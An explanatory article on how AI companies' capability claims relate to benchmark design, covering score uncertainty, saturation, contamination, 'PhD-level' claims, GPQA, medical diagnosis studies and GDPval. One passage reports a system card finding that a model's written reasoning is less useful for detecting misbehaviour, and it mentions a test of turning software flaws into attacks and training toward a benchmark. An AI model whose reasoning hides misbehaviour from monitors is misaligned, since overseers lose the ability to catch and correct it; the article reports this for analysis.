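# How executive capability claims influence AI evaluation design and public benchmarks

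## Capability claims, benchmarks and the documents that carry them

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly make capability claims, which are public statements by a company or its executives about what its models can do. Most of the numbers behind these claims come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. Researchers used to make most of these comparisons in peer-reviewed papers. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that they have largely moved to press releases and company blog posts, where the companies highlight selected results.

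### Four kinds of claim

Capability claims vary widely in how easily outsiders can test them, and a score on a named benchmark is the easiest to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post announcing the model of that name, gives a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Anyone with the questions, the model and the same settings could run the test again. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote that headline claims are often misleading but that specific claims about benchmark performance are "almost always correct".

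Claims that compare a model with people are harder to check. The Astra post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt reported that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels. A human baseline is the score people reach on the same tasks under stated conditions, so a reader needs to know who the people were, how long they had and what they could look up, which a phrase such as "PhD-level" doesn't specify.

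When an executive predicts that a model will do a research intern's work by a given month, nobody can test the prediction on the day it is made. It becomes testable later only if the executive defined in advance what would count as an intern's work.

General descriptions are the hardest to test. A short notice on OpenAI's community forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, opens with "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you." Taken literally, this conflicts with the company's own figures, which include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use that gives partial credit) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The release post also calls Astra the world's most intelligent model, yet its tables give Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and a competitor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 65.7. The lower score doesn't refute the description, because OpenAI never specified a measure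 of intelligence to test it against. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) starts from a sensible rule for such cases, that evidence bears on a particular claim and stronger claims need more evidence.

### How a benchmark produces a score

Suppose a company wants to know how good its model is at chemistry. Its staff write 100 questions, each with one correct answer, and a program gives the model a point for each answer that matches the key. The model gets 80 right, and the company reports a score of 80%.

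That number depends on several choices, including the harness and the effort setting. The harness is the software around the model during the test: its tools, memory, instructions and limits on time or cost. A harness that includes a calculator and a search engine may raise the score without any change to the model. The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. More effort generally brings better results at greater cost, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union.

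Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. They reword the instructions, try other settings and fix whatever made the model misread the task. Too little elicitation underrates the model, but too much on the questions that produce the final score fits the setup to those questions. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to tune on one part of a benchmark and report results only from another part they have not looked at. OpenAI discloses in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort" and that it ran its own models in a research environment or through its API, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

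The human baseline involves similar choices. Suppose ten graduate students average 70 on the chemistry questions, working for two hours without the internet. The model's score of 80 is higher than theirs, but it might not be if the same students had a search engine.

The score also depends on chance, because the 100 questions are a sample of all the chemistry questions the staff might have written, and a different 100 would have produced a somewhat different score. Evan Miller, then working at Anthropic, set out the standard formulas for this uncertainty in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. Here that is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.04. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, which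 gives 80% plus or minus about 8 points.

If a rival model scores 85 on the same test and an analyst treats the two scores as independent, the 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the rival's lead could easily be luck. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which narrows the margin because models tend to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of answers, the margin falls to roughly 7.5 points, which is still wider than the gap. Adding questions also narrows the margin, but it halves only when the number of questions quadruples, and it takes about 1,600 questions to get an 80% score down to plus or minus 2 points.

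Even these margins can be too small, because the simple formula assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test in which many questions share one passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for such calculations, also warns that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

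Broader claims about a model's capability need more evidence. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. The claim that a model "scored 80% on these 100 questions" covers only the fixed set. The claim that it "gets 80% of chemistry questions right" needs the wider margin of error for the whole population, and the claim that it "is good at chemistry" needs much more than statistical evidence.

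*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a third included a human baseline.

### How scores lose their meaning

A well-run benchmark can still mislead, for example when it is saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. If two models score 97 and 99 on the chemistry test, they differ by two questions, and a couple of mistakes in the answer key could explain the gap. Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on a mathematics part of the MMLU benchmark to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The chart behind those figures is labeled "Precision@50", which usually means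 the share of bad items among the fifty that a screening method ranked as most suspicious. If it means that here, the rate across a whole test is probably lower.

Companies tend to drop saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, and that the reports for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave it out. It cautions that a company may also omit a benchmark because of cost or market positioning. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company dropped a test because it was saturated or because the result was embarrassing.

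Contamination occurs when test questions have appeared in a model's training data, so the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen material about older flaws, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may be harder to exploit.

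A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of a developer who claims "mathematical reasoning" when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems. The two can differ. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME, a school competition often used to test models, bans calculators, so its problem setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME would not predict success with larger numbers.

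In 2026, Anthropic suspended access to its model Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment, comparing the same developers' output with and without the model. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than the older model on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, but the developers' proposed code changes were no more likely to be accepted into their projects when they had access to Fable 5. The benchmark lead may still be real, since developers mostly hand over clear, simple tasks that the older model may already have managed. Even so, the result shows that an 11-point lead on a benchmark may make no difference to the work a buyer has in mind.

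Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure, and this can happen without cheating. Suppose the company in the chemistry example notices that many of the 100 questions concern acids, and trains its next model on thousands of similar problems. The new model scores 92 but knows no more about the rest of chemistry than the old one did. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes such tailoring, in which developers pick training examples that closely resemble the test, and likens the effect to memorisation. Tailoring is harder to detect than contamination because no test questions enter the training data.

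### Executive remarks, release posts and system cards

Capability claims reach the public through three main channels. The first is executives' remarks in interviews, at launches and on social media. These have the widest audience, including journalists, investors, politicians and people who will never read a table of scores, but the least room for qualification. When OpenAI launched Astra, The Next Web (2026) observed that the accompanying claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, took most of the attention. The software vendor AI2sql's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, a weak source, attributes a line about the "AGI era" to the OpenAI executive Greg Brockman. Asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman reportedly described the term as a mission or spiritual concept, but this explanation spread less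 widely than the original line.

A release post is a company's public announcement of a new model and its headline scores, written mainly for customers, software developers and the press. The Astra post combines general descriptions, customers' endorsements, tables comparing the model's scores with those of its rivals, and footnotes on how the company ran the tests. Journalists then condense these posts further. Anthropic announced Fable 5 in June 2026 as state-of-the-art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that it outscored OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models "on all benchmarks, per Anthropic". *More than Marketing?* (2024), which draws on interviews with 19 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, warns that benchmark results may not give users enough information to choose a model for their own purposes.

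A system card is the longer technical document that a company publishes with a model, covering its evaluations, risks and safeguards. The company writes it for safety researchers, outside evaluators and regulators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists among its opening points that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and that its written reasoning was less useful than its predecessor's for detecting misbehaviour. The release post mentions both facts only after its sections on office work and coding. System cards also change after launch. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the original tests. Few readers of the launch coverage will have seen the correction.

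### The suspected loop

Together, these pieces suggest how claims and tests could reinforce each other. An executive makes a capability claim, which becomes a goal for the company. Staff build or choose a benchmark for that goal, and the company publishes the favourable scores. Executives then cite those scores to support a larger claim.

This is a hypothesis, but there are reasons to take it seriously. *Unsteady Metrics* counted the benchmarks in 2025 release announcements and concluded that they now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measuring tools. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies gain a stronger incentive to shape benchmark design as more comes to depend on the scores. However, an incentive to shape a test doesn't prove that anyone did, and a company can use scores to tell a story without having built the tests for that purpose.

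The same pattern could arise innocently. Companies need harder tests once models saturate the old ones, whatever their executives have promised, and scores rise because models improve. Setting a goal and measuring progress towards it is ordinary engineering. It misleads only when the test is much narrower than the claim, or when unfavourable results are left out.

Each link therefore needs its own evidence. Showing that a claim shaped a test requires dated documents in which the claim comes before the test and the designers refer to it. A benchmark that outsiders had finished before the executive spoke would count against the idea. Showing that companies publish only flattering results requires knowing what they measured and withheld. The Astra post is evidence against the crudest version of this hypothesis, since OpenAI included several comparisons that its own model lost. The last link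 is the easiest to check, because executives make their claims in public, where anyone can see whether they cite the earlier scores.

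## What "expert-level" and "PhD-level" assert

The day before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the model "really feels like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic", as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (2025). At the launch, Altman used the stronger phrase "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", as quoted in *GPT-5*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that is highly critical of the model.

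An expert-level claim like this can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Reading | What the speaker asserts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | The model outscores experts on a test | Scores for the model and the experts on the same questions, with the experts' fields, time and reference materials stated |
| Preference | Experts like the model's work at least as much as a colleague's | Blind comparisons by people in the profession, who don't know which piece came from the model |
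| Job | The model can do what an expert is employed to do | Trials in real workplaces over weeks or months, counting errors, supervision and results |
| All fields | The model matches experts in every subject | Any of the above, repeated across a fair sample of subjects |

Altman probably didn't mean that GPT-5 could do an expert's whole job. OpenAI's term for systems that could do such jobs on a very large scale is AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Goldman reports that Altman described GPT-5 only as a significant step towards it. But the phrase "any topic" clearly suggests expertise in every field.

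Tests such as OpenAI's GDPval measure which work graders prefer, using tasks modelled on real work products. These tasks resemble professional work more than exam questions do, but a grader who compares two finished documents may never learn whether the advice in either would have worked.

### The dispute over GPT-5

A month after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of OpenAI's rival Google DeepMind, called such descriptions "nonsense". He conceded in the same answer that current systems "have some capabilities that are PhD level", a remark Tangermann also quotes in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*. But he objected that they were not capable in general, since chatbots could still fail at school mathematics and simple counting if a user put the question in a certain way. Hassabis therefore accepted something like the exam reading and rejected the all-fields one. He has an obvious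 motive as a competitor, and Tangermann points out that Google's own models made similar mistakes, but neither fact weakens his argument.

Simple mistakes matter here because of what we normally infer from a doctorate. Human abilities tend to occur together, so we can safely assume that someone who solves hard problems in quantum mechanics can also count. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, make the same point about the bar exam. A good result suggests that a person will make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job, but it doesn't show whether a model could counsel a nervous client. They conclude that for AI the exam measures only performance on the exam. That seems too strong, since a model may well carry some of the skill over to other tasks, but anyone who relies on the wider inference needs to test it.

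Marcus collected errors that users found within hours of GPT-5's launch, including trouble following the rules of chess. One such failure refutes "expert in anything" if the phrase is taken literally. But these examples are weak evidence of how often the model fails, because people post ridiculous answers and rarely post routine correct ones. Marcus also found that GPT-5 correctly answered several of the first questions in an hour's trial, and wrote that it was "not a terrible model".

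The computer scientist Lance Fortnow tried to give "PhD-level" a testable meaning in Computational Complexity's *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025). Fortnow proposed defining it as the ability to understand a well-presented research paper or talk in one's field, rather than as factual knowledge, which anyone can look up. Many doctoral programmes already test this ability with an oral exam on a list of papers. Fortnow questioned GPT-5 about two recent papers on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, and judged that it would probably have passed such an exam, although its answers were more technical than Fortnow would have liked.

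This is an anecdote from one examiner asking about two papers, but other people could repeat the exercise in their own fields. A reader raised a deeper problem in a comment on the post. Oral exams work for people because people can't remember much that they don't understand. If a model can, the same answers are weaker evidence that it understands.

Fortnow's definition also leaves out original research, the main requirement for a doctorate. Fortnow wrote in September 2025 that language models mostly hadn't managed that yet, but they have since. A year later, OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The proof is direct evidence about research in mathematics, which no exam score could have supplied.

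### GPQA and its two groups of experts

Many expert-level claims rest on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a multiple-choice exam in biology, physics and chemistry. Its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, is among the few benchmarks that Baack and colleagues found to be widely used across companies. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* cited GPQA Diamond when announcing that the o1 model had overtaken experts with PhDs. The company explained that this didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Altman did not include this qualification when he described GPT-5 eleven months later.

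David Rein and colleagues, from New York University and Anthropic, designed GPQA to study scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems on questions that those people can't answer themselves. Experiments on this need questions with reliable answers that an intelligent non-expert can't simply find online.

To get the questions, the team hired people who had a PhD or were studying for one. A writer drafted a question with four options and an explanation of the answer. A second expert in the same field answered it and suggested changes, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could search the web freely but not consult AI models, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. Writers earned bonuses when the experts answered correctly and the people from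 other fields did not.

The experts got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The outsiders, who were highly trained in other subjects and could use the internet, got 34%, only a little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. The experts' and outsiders' scores also appear in LabIndex, an unsigned online index. The outsiders' result suggests that Altman's phrase "in any topic" does not describe the expertise of an ordinary PhD holder. A model that does well in all three sciences has a breadth that none of these people had.

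The experts scored higher on the 198-question Diamond subset, at 81.3% according to LabIndex. *All evaluations*, the benchmark company Artificial Analysis' guide to its tests, attributes the 65% and 34% to Diamond instead, which overstates a model's lead over the experts by 16 points.

Even 81.3% is a doubtful baseline. The team chose Diamond questions largely because the experts had answered them correctly and most outsiders had not, so the selection itself raised those experts' average. When OpenAI recruited new experts for its o1 comparison, they averaged 69.7% on the same subset. Differences in recruitment or effort may explain part of the gap, but we should expect a lower score from people whose answers had no role in choosing the questions.

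### What Astra's 96.0% shows

Astra's score of 96.0% on Diamond is about 190 correct answers out of 198, with a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way by the standard formula. Astra is therefore far ahead of both groups of experts, and the claim holds for this exam if it is read as a claim about exam scores.

The score is much weaker evidence of whether Astra is better than other models. OpenAI's table gives its competitors between 92.6% and 95.3%, and the smallest gap between Astra and a competitor is one or two questions. OpenAI also reports each model's best result, which slightly favours whichever model it tried at more effort settings. The evaluation company Vals AI considers the benchmark saturated and no longer runs it on new models (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

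Flawed questions make the last few points of a GPQA score hard to interpret. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. Astra missed only about eight questions in total, so if the estimate is right, it gave the expected answer to at least half of the defective ones. Some of these may be badly worded but still let a good chemist guess the intended answer. Astra may also have learned answers during training, since the questions have been public since 2023. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

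The subject mix limits the claim further. Chemistry makes up 47% of Diamond, physics 43% and biology 10%. There are only about 20 biology questions, so a single mistake moves a model's biology score by around five points. Law, history, economics and engineering don't appear, so Diamond gives only limited evidence on the all-fields reading. It gives no direct evidence on the job reading, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't require anyone to decide which problem is worth solving, design an experiment or notice after three months that the original plan was wrong.

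### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam covers more subjects, from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew, and nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. The organisers tested every question on leading AI models and rejected those that a model could answer. GPQA had instead filtered its questions by how people did. Riemer and Peter report that OpenAI's o1 scored 8% when the exam came out in early 2025. The selection almost guaranteed a score that low, so the score didn't measure how far models were below human experts.

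The best score had risen to 38.3% by January 2026. OpenAI's September 2026 table lists scores of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools such as search.

Humanity's Last Exam states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, which have definite answers that a grader can check. It adds that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence". The paper therefore supports a claim about exam performance, but not the further claim that a model can do an expert's job. "Expert-level" here also refers to the difficulty of questions that experts wrote, rather than to outscoring a measured group of experts.

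The exam is a better guide to breadth than GPQA, but its coverage is uneven because mathematics accounts for 41% of the questions. Baack and colleagues found that benchmarks presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning mostly draw on science and mathematics. A company that wanted to defend "any topic" would need results from fields where experts often disagree about the right answer, which are also the hardest fields to write such exams for.

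### A human baseline in medicine

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that compared doctors with MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a system that makes a language model play several doctors who debate a case. The system was "more than twice as accurate as general physicians" on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026).

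*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the test. It turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests by typing. A separate AI model holds the full case file and releases only what they ask for. Once they commit to a diagnosis, another model grades it from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct.

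MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly in the 2026 study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians diagnosed 36% correctly with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

On the hard cases, MAI-DxO was nearly four times as accurate as doctors who worked from memory but only about 2.3 times as accurate as doctors who could look things up. Microsoft's first announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), used the more flattering kind of comparison. It claimed a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians", and those physicians had worked without references.

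Nori and colleagues had a sensible reason for this rule. They wanted to measure what doctors could do unaided, and because the journal's cases are online, a doctor with a search engine might have found the published answer or got hints from an AI summary. But practising doctors do look things up, and Nori and colleagues acknowledged that the restriction was unrealistic. Allowing references, as the 2026 study did, gives a better idea of how the system compares with ordinary practice.

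The 21 doctors in the 2025 paper were from the US and UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. Their average accuracy was 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%. A headline comparing the system with the best doctor instead of the average one would have reported an advantage of about two to one.

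The 2026 comparison again used generalists working alone. Hospitals would normally refer cases like these to specialists or teams, who took no part. Specialists would presumably have done better in their own fields, though nobody knows by how much. Nori and colleagues themselves asked whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. They argued that no single doctor could be expected to master such a range of cases.

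The right baseline depends on what the AI would replace or assist. A generalist with reference books is a fair comparison for a remote clinic with one general practitioner and no specialist nearby, but not for a large teaching hospital.

The results also depend on the type of case. The 2025 set included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so the researchers couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there. Family doctors spend much of the day deciding that nothing serious is wrong. The emergency cases in the 2026 study are closer to ordinary practice, and there the system's lead over physicians shrank from 47 points to 33. The lead is still large, but it comes from a text simulation, which can't measure treatment quality or patient outcomes.

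The scores also reflect the underlying language models more than Microsoft's software. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's coverage, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, given only a short, simple prompt, scored 78.9% on the complex cases, about four points below MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases, Microsoft's software hardly improved GPT-5's accuracy. Its clearest benefit with GPT-5 was cutting the estimated bill for a complex case by about $3,000.

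Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the result as a step towards "medical superintelligence", and the company titled its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft defines the term as the ability to outperform the strongest human-led health systems in medical reasoning and coordination at every stage of care. The study compared its system with individual generalists on one stage of care, diagnosis. Suleyman's wording, "a step towards", allows for that difference, but a reader who sees only the headline would not know how large it is.

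Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that comes closer to testing whether MAI-DxO can do a doctor's job. Patients who agree to take part will receive their normal care and also talk to MAI-DxO, and the researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. The study will include real patients, some of whom will turn out not to be seriously ill. It won't show what happens when patients follow the system's advice, because their doctors will treat them as usual.

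### Puffery and claims that need proof

American law draws a similar line between vague praise and claims that someone can check. Puffery is praise so general or exaggerated that reasonable buyers wouldn't rely on it as fact, such as "the best coffee in the world", and companies don't have to prove it. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before they make it. Lawyers call this substantiation.

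Whether a phrase is puffery or a factual claim can depend on what surrounds it. In 2000, in Pizza Hut's suit against Papa John's, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's ran it beside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim influenced buyers.

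The FTC applied the substantiation rule to an AI accuracy claim in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found the detector 53% accurate on general-purpose writing, barely better than a coin toss. According to the complaint, Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The final order bars the company from making claims about the effectiveness of such products unless the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them.

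A score on a named benchmark, such as 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, is clearly a factual claim, and so is "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". "PhD-level expert" is harder to classify. OpenAI could argue that "feels like talking to" describes an impression, and that nobody takes "in anything" literally. A regulator could answer that the word "legitimate" leads people to take the claim seriously, and that OpenAI launched GPT-5 with benchmark results covering mathematics, coding and health, much as Papa John's ran its slogan beside details about sauce and dough. If the regulator prevailed, OpenAI would have to show the evidence it had when Altman spoke, and exam scores would be enough only if buyers understood the phrase to be about exams.

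## Two company goals that became evaluations

OpenAI has twice set a public goal and then published its own measurements of how close it had come. The first goal was AGI, which its 2018 charter defines as machines that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In September 2025, about seven weeks after Altman compared GPT-5 with a PhD-level expert, OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks from 44 occupations. A month later, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki announced a much narrower goal, an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached that goal.

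### From a definition to a list of jobs

The link between the AGI definition and GDPval is mostly in the wording. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes its subject as "economically valuable tasks", which echoes the definition. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), presents the test as part of the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone. Neither text gives the definition as the reason for the design. The paper's acknowledgements thank Altman and Pachocki, among dozens of others, for discussion, assistance and review, but don't show what either contributed.

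The researchers chose the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, government and health care. In each sector they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classify the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting for relevance, importance and frequency. The published list has 44 occupations, five for every sector except retail, which has four. People in these jobs earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Some entries are surprising, including registered nurses, concierges and private detectives. For nurses, GDPval can test written work such as a care plan, but not the care itself.

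OpenAI then hired professionals to write the tasks. They needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, averaged 14, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work, which serves as the human baseline. In one public task, which appears in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a sound technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker.

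The average task takes a professional seven hours, and the longest take weeks. Reviewers checked each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and its launch scores come from those.

To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each result, so a model's score summarises 1,980 verdicts. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, occasionally referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a different professional would fairly often have picked a different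 winner.

This design fits the "economically valuable" part of the AGI definition well, since GDP and pay determined which jobs went in. It covers "most" work only in part, because it leaves out manual labour and tasks that depend on conversation, personal data or a company's own software. It hardly tests whether a system is "highly autonomous". Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that each request comes with its full context, while people at work often have to find out what the task is. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. In a side experiment, the model did worse when the researchers cut some of the context from the requests.

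Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first in September 2025, with graders judging 47.6% of its work at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI published this result even though it favored a competitor, so it wasn't only trying to flatter its own products. It was less careful in describing the trend. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that performance "more than doubled" from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in one place and "more than tripled" in another. The company also said that models completed the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts, but noted that these figures left out the time people spend checking, correcting and using the results.

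### What a win-or-tie rate counts

GDPval's headline number is a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work at least as good as the human's. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a February review for Epoch AI, splits the leading scores into wins and ties. The first three rows below are the review's figures or follow from them by subtraction, and the remaining rows are calculated.

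| Share of comparisons | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's work better | 60% | 50% |
| Tie | 14% | 21% |
| Professional's work better | 26% | 29% |
| Model's win-or-tie rate | 74% | 71% |
| Professional's win-or-tie rate | 40% | 50% |
| Model's score if a tie counts as half | 67% | 60.5% |

"Xhigh" is a very high effort setting. The two models are three points apart on the headline rate, which combines wins and ties, but ten points apart on outright wins, because GPT-5.2 (xhigh) made up much of the difference with ties. Brand and Burnham still prefer the combined rate, since some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. That is a fair reason, but counting ties with wins makes the number easy to misread.

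A model is at parity with the professional when its win-or-tie rate is 50% plus half the tie rate. If two equally good accountants compete and graders call 21% of the comparisons ties, the accountants split the other 79% evenly, so each wins 39.5% and has a win-or-tie rate of 60.5%. GPT-5.2 (xhigh), at 71%, was therefore about ten points above parity, rather than the 21 points that many readers will infer by treating 50% as parity. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was below parity whatever its share of ties.

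The three-point gap between the two versions of GPT-5.2 could easily be due to chance. If we treat each of the 220 tasks as a single verdict, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way on a score of 74%. Several verdicts per task would narrow the margin somewhat, but Brand and Burnham point out that OpenAI didn't state how many graders it used in evaluations after the original paper.

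The rate also doesn't measure how badly a model loses. Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. A report with an ugly table and a report that answers the wrong question each count as one loss. An employer deciding how much checking to pay for would want to know how serious the losses in the 26% were.

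The best GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 74% in less than five months. Better models probably account for most of the increase, though elicitation can also raise scores. In the original study, a general instruction to check the work carefully and look at the finished files raised GPT-5's win rate by about five points. OpenAI also trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether its performance on GDPval would improve, and it did. The company described this as an internal experiment, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained any released model this way. But within one launch post, OpenAI treated GDPval as both a measure of progress and a training target, which is the situation Goodhart's law warns about. By February, Brand and Burnham thought GDPval was closer to saturation than two similar tests, and OpenAI left it out of a later release table.

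### Three tests of paid work

Those two tests are the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents. Like GDPval, they are meant to measure whether AI can do paid work, but their top scores in February 2026 were much lower.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Mercor, which supplies expert-made training data | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company |
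| Tasks | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) | 240 (10 public) |
| Origin | Professionals in 44 occupations wrote them | Bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote them | Freelancers had already done them for clients on the website Upwork |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks it against a list of facts | Experts compare the work with the freelancer's |
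| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

These percentages aren't on the same scale, and each gap has its own explanation. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of multimedia projects, such as a 3D model and five animations for a set of earbuds, which took a freelancer 60 hours. Models are generally weaker at such work than at text, and they also had to use less capable substitutes for Photoshop, which doesn't run on the Linux desktop that the developers provided. Brand and Burnham suspected that the early runs, which had a one-hour limit, underrated the models. The developers then extended the limit and installed more software, and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

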